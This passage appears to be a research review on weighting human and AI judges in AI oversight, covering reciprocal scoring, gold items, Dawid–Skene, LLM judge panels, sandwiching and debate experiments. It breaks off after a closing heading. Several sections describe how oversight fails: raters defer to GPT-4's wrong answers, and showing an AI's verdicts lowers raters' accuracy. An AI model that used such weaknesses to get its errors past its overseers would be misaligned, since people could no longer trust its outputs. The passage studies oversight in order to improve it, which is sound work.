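*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that divides forecasters with good records into two groups. Each person answers only one question and is rewarded for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and forecast well, the best way to predict that median is to work out the true answer.

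In a randomised experiment on questions with known answers, forecasters rewarded in this way were as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. The researchers then had superforecasters predict one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, so ordinary scoring was impossible.

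Forecasters are rewarded for agreeing with each other, and they can agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. All three outcomes pay the same, and no forecaster gains by being the only one to change their answer. The researchers show that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard and they all believe that careful work leads to the same answer.

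That second belief fails for the ten overseers. However they split into two groups of five, each of the three who see the flaw faces another group in which most people miss it. If they realise this, they earn more by predicting that the flawed argument is sound. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information, so that a discovery is unlikely to stay private. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That calculation doesn't apply when people miss a fact because they had the same training, since their chances aren't independent.

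### Combining agreement with a track record

Atanasov and Himmelstein compared several of these signs with track records on the same 515 forecasters. They split each person's questions at random into two halves and used one half to predict accuracy on the other.

| Sign | Strength of correlation with accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the consensus | 0.60 |
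| Small revisions | 0.45 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Weighting people by their closeness to the consensus worked nearly as well as weighting them by past accuracy, and it didn't require any answers. The gap may be smaller in practice, because past accuracy becomes less informative over time. The correlation between people's accuracy rankings from one season to the next was only about 0.4.

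Past accuracy can also be combined with closeness to the consensus. Atanasov and Himmelstein's model used both, measuring closeness on the new questions, and gave them roughly equal influence. A person's record shows whether they are usually good, and unusual distance from the consensus may show that they have misread a particular question. But a person with a rare, correct insight is also far from the consensus, and distance was more useful for identifying poor forecasters than outstanding ones.

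Seeds can show when it is safe to use agreement. If the majority is usually right on seeds of every kind that appears among the targets, agreement is useful extra evidence. If the majority repeatedly fails on one kind, the organiser should ignore agreement on questions of that kind and rely on the records of the people who got those seeds right. Seeds can also determine whose agreement counts, as in reciprocal scoring, where the forecasters are chosen for their past accuracy.

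Atanasov and Himmelstein expect agreement with the consensus to be most valuable in tournaments on existential risk, where many answers come too late to build a record. A shared mistake could also last longest on those questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI, so scoring people by closeness to the consensus would have penalised the few who predicted it correctly.

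## Known-answer items in data labelling and in panels of language models

Companies and researchers who pay people to label data check the work using both known answers and agreement between workers. They usually leave the known-answer items, called gold items, unmarked so that workers can't save their effort for them. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), the researchers labelled 12 examples themselves, used five to choose skilled crowdworkers, and put the other seven into every batch of 32.

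Organisers most often use gold scores to decide who may work. Workers who fail get a weight of zero, and those who pass usually count equally. Some organisers also tie pay to gold items. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes a scheme that multiplies a worker's pay for each correct answer to a gold item and reduces it for each one skipped. This scheme gives workers a reason to skip questions they are unsure about.

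Workers usually answer few gold items. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb for tasks such as guessing prices, which sets the number of gold items at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Someone who labels 400 items would answer 20 gold ones, which is enough to catch a person who clicks at random but too few to rank workers of similar skill.

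*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls highly skewed answers the biggest threat to tests that use known-answer (gold) items, since a worker who always gives the most common answer will score well. An organiser can add more gold items with rarer answers or score each type of answer separately. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can also work together to identify gold items that come up repeatedly and take more care over them, so that their scores on these items no longer reflect their ordinary work.

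Even a fair gold score may not predict a worker's accuracy on harder items of the same kind. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked crowdworkers to draw boxes around every face in photographs containing up to 14 faces, and accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. Of the first five remedies they tried, including bonuses and splitting up the task, only "visible gold" helped. This method showed workers how well they had done on a gold item soon after they answered it. An improved version raised accuracy by 7.5% over the baseline. Such feedback improves the labels but complicates weighting, because when a worker learns from it, their early gold scores no longer reflect their current accuracy.

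### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating each worker's error rates even when nobody knows any of the answers. The analyst usually starts with the majority's answer to each item, then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current answers as true, and calculate how often each worker gives each answer when a particular answer is true. Also calculate how common each true answer is.
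2. Treat those rates as true, and use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to every item.

The analyst repeats the steps until the figures settle. After the first round, an item with a 70% chance of being correct counts as 0.7 of a correct item and 0.3 of a wrong one.

Suppose three workers review 100 outputs, and the majority accepts 80 of them.

| | Accepts, of the 80 the majority accepted | Accepts, of the 20 the majority rejected |
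|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 76 (95%) | 2 (10%) |
| Worker B | 60 (75%) | 8 (40%) |
| Worker C | 56 (70%) | 6 (30%) |

Only A rejected four of the 80. In the second step, the odds that one of those four is correct are

(80/20) × (0.05/0.90) × (0.75/0.40) × (0.70/0.30) = 0.97,

which is a probability of 49%. Another round lowers it to 38%. The two outputs that only A accepted go from "wrong" to an 87% chance of being correct after the first round. A can now overrule B and C together, and the only evidence of A's skill is the pattern of agreement among the three.

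If the organiser has gold items, the analyst keeps their answers fixed while re-estimating the rest. This may help less than expected. The method assumes that workers err independently given the true answer, which was false for the ten overseers in the earlier example, seven of whom always missed the same statistical flaw. The first step would estimate that those seven are right 88% of the time and the three who catch the flaw 68%, when the reverse is true. If 50 of 1,000 arguments were gold, with the same share of flawed ones, the estimates would still be 87% and 69%, because the other 950 arguments would outweigh the gold ones. Estimating the error rates from the gold items alone would avoid this problem, but the sample would be much smaller.

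Some projects drop workers based on how well their answers agree with those of others. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) collected five crowdworkers' answers to each task and scored the workers with MACE, a relative of the Dawid–Skene model. It then removed the lowest scorer's answers and repeated this until agreement was high enough. This method may remove a worker who disagreed because they noticed something the others missed.

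### How AI developers choose raters

In 2022 OpenAI screened contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by comparing their rankings of model answers with those of its own researchers, whose opinions served as the answer key.

More recent projects put great weight on professional experience. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of how well models do real office work. The experts who wrote the tasks needed at least four years in their occupation and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human's without knowing which was which, taking over an hour per comparison on average. In *Contribute to real-world knowledge work*, OpenAI asks future contributors for at least five years' experience. For medical conversations, OpenAI had at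 least three physicians review every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

xAI, which develops the Grok models, has tested raters already on its staff. The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025) reports that the company gave some of them a series of tests shortly before the cuts, and afterwards announced plans to expand its team of specialists tenfold. An advertisement for humanities raters, xAI's *AI Tutor*, asks for people who can find hidden premises and judge whether an argument is valid. Reviewers of safety arguments need much the same skill, and an organiser could test it with arguments whose flaws are already known.

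GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right and one wrong answer, and the graders were equally skilled and erred independently, each grader would be right about 82% of the time. But graders also considered style and layout, where there may be no right answer, and they could share a professional habit that has little to do with quality.

### Gold scores and subjective ratings

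In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tested whether screening people on questions with known answers finds good judges of summaries. They asked 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate three summaries on six qualities, such as coherence and whether the summary kept the most important information. The researchers' own ratings were the answer key. Only 26 people passed with at most one mistake, and 12 of them completed a second, longer task.

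Eight of the 12 finished a further set of ratings. Their agreement with one another was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 unscreened workers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On a sample of 50 questions, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with experts' ratings, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, about as wide as one would expect from ten independent questions. The true correlation could therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative. Screening clearly increased agreement, but the study can't show whether it increased accuracy.

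In a larger dataset, crowdworkers agreed with each other but hardly at all with experts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, analysed ratings of 1,600 summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. On average, a crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with those of the other four. The correlation between the two panels' average ratings was at most 0.07 on any of four qualities. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which news article was summarised but not detectably on which system wrote the summary, whereas the experts' ratings differed between systems.

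An organiser who looked only at agreement would find both panels reliable. If all eight people formed one panel, the crowdworkers would outnumber the experts, and weights learned from agreement could favour them. Narayanan doesn't establish which panel was right. It was also easier for the experts to agree with each other, because they saw their colleagues' first ratings before giving their final ones.

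Many gold items are too easy to measure judgment on harder cases. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective labelling, used check questions on which nearly everybody had already agreed. These can show that a worker understands the instructions, but they are weak evidence of the worker's judgment on disputed cases. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) used a deliberately simple check, which only 24% of crowdworkers passed. Two language models also passed, but the study found that models still had room to improve on subtler errors.

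Errors planted in otherwise realistic work make better gold items. *LongEval* (2023) describes a qualification task in which people had to say whether a long summary contained a planted error. Crowdworkers were right 62% of the time and freelancers with professional writing experience 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The task is very close to checking real summaries for mistakes, but the results are weaker evidence about who can judge whether a summary is well written. Practitioners interviewed for *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) thought gold items might not apply at all to work such as creative writing, leaving organisers to check the results by hand.

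### Cooke's method with language models as experts

Transfer is easier to measure in language models, which can answer thousands of questions with known answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) treated models as a panel of experts. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten choices. Each model gave a probability for every choice. They used 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds and the other 80% as targets, and averaged the results over five random splits.

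They call their weights "Cooke-style", but the formula differs from the Classical Model's:

weight ∝ exp(average of ln p over the seeds in that subject),

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This makes the weight proportional to the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model with a mean of 0.8 gets twice the weight of one with 0.4. The formula rewards knowing the answer as well as calibration, has no cut-off, and is far less steep than the Classical Model's score.

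The table shows the percentage of target questions each method got right. The smaller panel had three leading models, and the larger one added four others of mixed ability.

| Panel and test | Best single model | Majority vote | Equal weights | One weight per model | Separate weights by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 models, MMLU | 93.8 | 94.2 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| 3 models, MMLU-Pro | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 86.9 | 88.0 |
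| 7 models, MMLU | 93.5 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| 7 models, MMLU-Pro | 88.0 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 87.0 | 87.8 |

Weighting by subject was four percentage points more accurate than equal weights when seven models took the harder test. But the weighted seven did no better than the best single model or the weighted three, so the weights mainly undid the harm from adding weaker members. An organiser who wanted only the most accurate answers to MMLU-Pro could have used the seeds to pick one model. The panel was less often confidently wrong, giving wrong answers with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, against 3.3% for the best single model. Equal weights achieved the same reduction, because averaging different opinions lowers confidence whatever the weights.

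Zheng and Zhang then added simulated bad experts, which answered at random, always chose the same option or put high probability on a wrong answer. As their number grew, performance fell sharply under majority voting but much less with weights from seeds. Using separate weights for each subject made little difference, because these experts were bad at every subject.

In a harder test, the researchers combined three real models with five simulated experts who were good at only some subjects. In one version, the simulated experts were excellent in one subject and unreliable in the others. In the other version, they were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics.

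| Targets | Equal weights | One weight per model | Separate weights by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, with specialists | 97.9% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
| Economics, with experts wrong about economics | 67.4% | 84.7% | 88.9% |

On the business questions, giving each model a single weight across all subjects did much worse than weighting the models equally, because the specialists' poor records in other subjects had reduced their influence in the one subject they knew. An organiser risks the same result by scoring overseers on whatever seed questions are available. On economics, a good general record was still useful, but less so than a record in economics.

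Narrower records need more seeds. On MMLU-Pro with the seven real models, weighting each model separately by subject gave the right answer 85.9% of the time with five seeds per subject and 87.4% with fifty. With a single weight per model, accuracy rose only from 86.5% to 86.8%, so pooling seeds across subjects was better when there were very few. Records may also add little if the experts are much alike. In *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts*, Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) asked one model to answer as a specialist in medicine, physics or computer science. Weights that changed with each question gave the same average accuracy as fixed ones, 66.5%.

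Zheng and Zhang drew their seeds at random from the same subjects as the targets, which makes transfer about as easy as it can be. They acknowledge that the weights may not generalise if the seeds don't reflect the targets. A stricter test would leave whole subjects out of the seeds.

### Weaver

When few answers are known, an organiser can combine them with agreement among the raters. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a system called Weaver. A language model wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 other models, the "verifiers", scored them so the system could pick the best.

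The verifiers differed greatly in quality. With every answer labelled, learned weights beat a plain average by up to 11.2 percentage points. But learning the weights from labels for just 1% of the questions reduced accuracy by 20.1% on average. Weaver therefore uses that 1%, typically five to ten questions, to estimate quantities such as the overall share of correct answers. It discards the poorest verifiers and infers the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree.

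This is possible because agreement reveals discrimination if verifiers err independently. Let b be the share of answers that are correct, and Dᵢ and Dⱼ the discrimination of two verifiers. Then

P(both accept) − P(i accepts) × P(j accepts) = b(1 − b)DᵢDⱼ.

Three verifiers give three such equations with three unknowns. If half the answers are correct and the left-hand sides are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02, the three values of D are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Reversing the signs of all three values fits the equations equally well, so the analyst must assume that most verifiers are better than chance. Shared mistakes also increase the left-hand side, so the verifiers who make them appear more skilled than they are.

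Weaver picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average across four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The model's first answer was right 68.4% of the time, and its most common answer 72.2%. Weaver came close to the maximum possible score of 91.9%, the share of questions for which at least one of the 100 answers was correct. It did less well on very hard mathematics problems, for which the model had produced few correct answers. Adding verifiers brought diminishing gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard examples.

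### Accurate judges with poor discrimination

A judge model can also help to estimate how often another model is right. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked when this saves human work. People could simply check a random sample of the model's answers. Alternatively, they could check a sample to measure the judge's error rates, let the judge assess everything else, and correct the result:

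estimated accuracy = (share the judge accepts − share of wrong answers it accepts) / discrimination.

Dividing by a small discrimination magnifies every error in the estimates. Choi and colleagues define label efficiency as the number of human labels needed for direct checking divided by the number needed to measure the judge's error rates, for the same precision. If θ is the true accuracy of the model under review, s and a are the shares of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and D = s − a, then

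label efficiency = θ(1 − θ)D² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(a(1 − a))]².

Two invented judges illustrate the difference from plain accuracy. Both review a model that is right 80% of the time.

| | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy | Discrimination | Label efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 95% | 60% | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Strict judge | 82% | 8% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

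The lenient judge closely resembles a real case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro. Sonnet's accuracy was 0.84, but its label efficiency was 0.25, so using it would take four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of those questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have had an accuracy of about 0.81.

Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another, which made 56 pairs. Only six pairs had a label efficiency above 1. The highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. On a second test, with questions about images, no pair exceeded 1. Even these figures overstate the judges' usefulness, because they are calculated as if judgments were free and unlimited, and they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test the judge on.

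Direct checking gave a good estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy. When 200 labels were divided among the model's confidence levels in proportion to the number of answers in each, the typical error was about 2.5 percentage points. Dividing the labels equally raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into only a few levels. Organisers can use the same proportional sampling to choose which outputs to check and turn into seeds for human overseers.

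### From models to people

The mathematics in these studies applies to any judge, human or not. The trade-off between broad and narrow records should hold for people too, since it arises whenever skill varies by subject and known-answer items are scarce.

Zheng and Zhang's largest gains came from panels with simulated members that were designed to fail. A developer that hires experienced professionals and tests them first should have fewer terrible judges to exclude, so it should gain less from weighting them. But people with different training may share fewer mistakes than language models do, which would make their separate judgments more valuable.

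Records are also harder to collect on people than on models. Choi and colleagues gathered 413,562 judgments on MMLU-Pro from eight models. At GDPval's pace of about an hour per comparison, one person would need 500 hours to judge fifty seeds in each of ten subjects. Over that time the person would learn, get tired and perhaps start to recognise the gold items, so part of the record would no longer reflect how they judge.

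## Experiments with people who judge AI answers

Experiments on people who judge AI answers are small because human judgments are slow to collect. Most of them test whether some kind of help makes judges more accurate. Only a few report how much accuracy varied between judges, and performance weighting cannot help unless it does vary.

### Sandwiching

Testing whether people can oversee a model on questions they can't check requires someone who knows the answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching, in which the experimenter picks questions that are too hard for the judges but that experts can answer. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the judges and that of the experts. The judges try to reach the right answer with the model's help, and the experimenter scores them against the experts' answers. The experimenter can therefore treat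 the questions as seeds, even though they are target questions for the judges.

Bowman and colleagues carried out an early test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People answered questions from MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test, while talking to a language model. They did better than people without the model and the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped.

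Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the transcripts and proposed a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. People who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People did best when they sent no messages. This suggests that they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. If the person and the model get different questions right, the pair can score higher this way than either would alone, even if the person never catches the model in a mistake.

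Longer conversations might only reflect harder questions, but that fits the same explanation, since people didn't need to ask about what they already knew. The explanation doesn't apply to the reading test, where conversation length had no clear link with accuracy. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, so they had little knowledge of their own.

People's records on questions like those in MMLU would mostly rank them by general knowledge. That ranking is useful while people have knowledge the model lacks, but less useful as models' knowledge grows.

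### A model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on subjects judges would know little about. Their 106 participants were freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had answered 36 of the 48 correctly, but the participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

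For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and revised their probabilities. Next they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave their final probabilities. Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

After about 16 hours of research each, participants were right 74% of the time without the suggested questions and 73% of the time with them. The difference was not significant, and both groups did slightly worse than the 75% they would have scored by simply deferring.

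Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took that as confirmation. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. But there were only 12 wrong answers, so a few unusually misleading ones could have had a large effect on this result.

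People moved less towards the model's answer when that answer was wrong, as they had in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model. Recchia and colleagues report in a longer version of the paper that talking to the model in the preliminary experiment multiplied the odds people gave its answer by about 4.5 when the answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would have moved to 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one. The judges therefore had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but wrong answers still persuaded them more often than dissuaded them.

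### Did the judges differ enough to weight?

Recchia and colleagues designed the main experiment to compare two kinds of help, but it also provides useful evidence about how judges differ, because everyone answered the same 48 questions. The table compares the standard deviation of people's accuracy with what luck would produce if everyone in a group had the same chance of being right on every question. The last row covers a separate group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers.

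| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw GPT-4's answer | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Saw GPT-4's answer and suggested questions | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Did not see GPT-4's answer | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Among the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, accuracy varied no more than luck would explain. This calculation slightly overstates the effect of luck, because some questions were easier for everybody. Suppose each person had a 90% chance of being correct on the questions GPT-4 got right and a 26% chance on those it got wrong. Average accuracy would still be 74%, but luck would produce a standard deviation of only 0.05. On that assumption, the true accuracy of the people who received suggested questions may have varied a little, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. The reliability of their scores would then be about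 one third, so weights based on them would still have mostly reflected luck.

The probabilities people gave to the correct answer also varied more between questions than between people. Recchia and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the log-odds of these probabilities and found a standard deviation of 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people. Starting from 50%, a question one standard deviation easier than average raises the probability given to the correct answer to 70%, while a person one standard deviation better than average raises it to 57%. Even the figure for people may overstate differences in skill, because someone who is usually right and states bold probabilities will do better on this measure than an equally accurate person who is more cautious.

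Professional experience in medicine or law did not significantly predict how well people did on the 48 questions. This is weak evidence against choosing judges by profession, because few participants had such experience and a doctor's knowledge would have helped mainly with the questions about surgery.

The ten people who worked without GPT-4's answers differed much more in accuracy. Two were right on 90% and 88% of the questions, better than all 106 people in the main experiment. Two others were right on only 50% and 58%, worse than 98% of the 106. Luck alone would produce a spread this wide less than once in a thousand times. Their scores had a reliability of about 0.7, high enough for weights to be worth considering.

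Deference could explain the contrast. If everyone always accepted GPT-4's answers, they would all score 36 out of 48, however much their abilities differed. Partial deference would narrow the spread less, by raising the scores of poor researchers and lowering those of good ones. But this group was tiny, and Recchia and colleagues recruited it separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so its members may have been more varied to begin with. The 106 had also passed a trial task, which may have removed the weakest candidates. At least one of them gave the work to somebody else, as the rules allowed, so not every record belonged to a single person.

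The researchers also trained a language model to imitate the two best performers, using 72 records of how they had researched the questions. The model then wrote simulated research on new questions, but it answered them no more accurately with this research than when asked directly.

General tests of reasoning also did not reliably identify good judges. In the preliminary experiment, accuracy correlated at 0.25 with a numeracy test and 0.15 with a logic test, and did not correlate significantly with two other tests. Each person had answered only four questions, so luck must have weakened any real link. The numeracy correlation is close to the 0.27 that Atanasov and Himmelstein found between reasoning tests and forecasting accuracy.

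### Overseers who always accept

Deference also distorts a record in a way that more seeds cannot fix. Suppose one overseer accepts every answer without reading it. A second one checks, and accepts 85% of right answers and catches 60% of wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts each of them gives depends on how often the model is right:

| | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 50% of the time | Discrimination |
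|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 90% | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Checks | 82.5% | 80% | 72.5% | 0.45 |

If the organiser uses seeds on which the model is right 90% of the time, the overseer who accepts every answer without reading it gets a better record than the one who checks. Log-odds weights based on those records would be 2.20 for the first overseer and 1.55 for the second, so a panel of the two would accept every answer, including those the second had correctly rejected. On targets where the model is right only half the time, the panel would be right 50% of the time, and the second overseer alone 72.5%.

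If the targets were also 90% correct and both kinds of error did equal harm, accepting everything would be the better policy, because even an answer that the second overseer rejects would have a 69% chance of being right. But then there would be no reason to pay for oversight. Organisers want overseers for questions on which the model may be much less reliable, or on which accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

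Giving acceptances and rejections separate log-odds weights solves the problem. An acceptance from someone who always accepts gets a weight of zero. For the overseer who checks, an acceptance gets a weight of 0.75 and a rejection 1.39. These weights don't depend on how often the model is right on the seeds, but they still assume the overseer will be equally good at checking the targets.

Estimating the two rates requires enough wrong answers. With 100 seeds, the standard error of the second overseer's discrimination is about 0.09 if half are wrong and about 0.16 if only 10 are. To match the precision of the half-wrong set, an organiser would need about 350 seeds from a model that is right 90% of the time and about 1,650 from one that is right 98% of the time. The more accurate the model, the more reason an organiser has to collect its errors deliberately or plant some instead of relying on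 a random sample of its answers.

If half the seeds are wrong, overseers who keep finding errors may become more suspicious than they are in ordinary work, which would make their rates on the seeds misleading. Mixing the seeds into a large amount of ordinary work would reduce this effect but take up more of the overseers' time.

An overseer can also reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most experiments record only whether judges reach the right verdict, not whether they find the actual problem. It provides five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Each dataset contains both correct and flawed solutions, and experts have marked or described the errors in most of the datasets. The programming dataset includes arguments that correctly conclude that a program is faulty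 but misidentify the fault.

Researchers built these datasets to test oversight methods and have so far used them to score models, but an organiser could use them as seeds for people. Each seed is more informative if people must also locate the flaw. If each solution has ten steps, someone who rejects half of all solutions at random and guesses the faulty step will reject half of the flawed ones but locate the flaw in only about one in twenty.

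### Fact-checkers with an AI assistant

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had raters recruited online judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini was accurate. Specially trained raters had already determined the correct answers. The researchers also built an AI rater, which searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was its most common answer, and its confidence was the share of its usable answers that matched the verdict.

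The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual human ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had between five and six human raters on average, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of the sentences. If five raters with the average accuracy had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual vote did much worse, presumably because nearly everyone found some sentences hard. Weighting raters by their individual accuracy would not have removed those shared mistakes.

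With a single weight for each judge, the AI rater's verdict would have decided every sentence. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. When Jain and colleagues used the human verdict on those 280 sentences and the AI verdict on the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. They chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to test it, which may have inflated the result, though a range of cut-offs improved accuracy. Zheng and Zhang's panels of language models also improved when their weights varied by subject.

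Jain and colleagues also gave raters different kinds of help from the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. When raters saw only its search results and selected passages, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not change significantly on those it had misjudged. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than raters with no help when it was wrong. When raters saw only the search results and passages, the combined system was right on 91.3% of all the sentences.

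A record therefore reflects how well a person judges with a particular tool. A rater who did well with evidence alone may do badly after seeing the AI's verdict. If an organiser changes the assistant, the old seed scores are no longer reliable, and the overseers may need to retake the test.

Raters' records also go out of date as people learn. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though this may be partly because weaker raters dropped out. Evidence from the AI no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's verdicts, reasoning and confidence made raters less accurate on the sentences the AI was unsure about.

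Unassisted raters were also more accurate on sentences the AI had misjudged when they were offered a bonus for accuracy (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without one). The difference was barely significant, and there was no significant gain overall. But it suggests that seed scores partly measure effort, which can change from week to week.

### Differences between judges of debates

The clearest claim that human judges differ comes from a debate experiment in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations. For comparison, some judges heard only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. With human debaters and advisers, judges were right 84% of the time after debates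 and 74% after hearing one adviser.

The two best judges together judged 36 debates between people and were right in all of them, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. If every judge had the same 84% chance of being right in each debate, a pair chosen in advance would get all 36 right about once in 500 attempts. But Michael and colleagues picked this pair afterwards from up to 19 judges, which makes the result much less surprising. There were 154 such debates, or about eight per judge if all 19 took part, which is too few to show which judges were good. The judges also learned the right answer after each debate, so they may have improved at different rates.

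In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after the first round or immediately after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond. In 38% they had overlooked a clear argument for the right answer. Some people probably make such mistakes more often than others. Their records might reflect this, and a low score would reduce their influence. It would be simpler, though, to require another round before anyone can give a verdict, as Michael and colleagues suggest.

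How much judges differ in accuracy may depend on whether the answer they hear argued is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compares 21 human judges, each of whom judged both debates and single advisers. Accuracy varied more between judges with single advisers than in debates. The extra variation came from cases in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer. When the adviser argued for the right one, accuracy varied about as much as it did in debates.

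Luck probably explains part of this, since scores near 50% vary more by chance than scores near 90%. Over 20 questions, the standard deviation due to luck would be 0.11 for a judge who is right half the time and 0.07 for one who is right 90% of the time. The researchers had also selected the judges partly for agreeing with one another, so a less carefully chosen group might differ more. Still, if judges differ mainly on wrong answers, seeds that are nearly all right answers won't reveal those differences. The result also suggests that weights add less when a debater is already pointing out the other side's errors.

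The largest of these experiments cannot test performance weights, because each person judged only one debate and so had no record. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. About half began with a mistaken view of the topic. Among people who read a debate and judged it alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

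Carro and colleagues also combined the judgments of small groups, weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The weighted vote did best, but by only 2.8 percentage points. The percentages suggest there were 72 groups, so the lead would be two groups. It had the same lead before the debate, so the weights did not increase the gain from debate. Stated confidence was a better guide to which individual judgments to trust. Judgments made after a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74% when the judge's confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

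People's confidence is less trustworthy when they hear only one side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after they heard a single adviser, which left them badly overconfident. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers had also heard only one side, and their confidence in its wrong answers grew. Weighting their votes by confidence could have given the most influence to the people GPT-4 had misled most. Before using confidence as a weight, an organiser should test overseers on seeds that include the model's errors, under the procedure they will use, to see whether confident overseers are right more often.

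## How far checkable items resemble the hard cases of AI oversight

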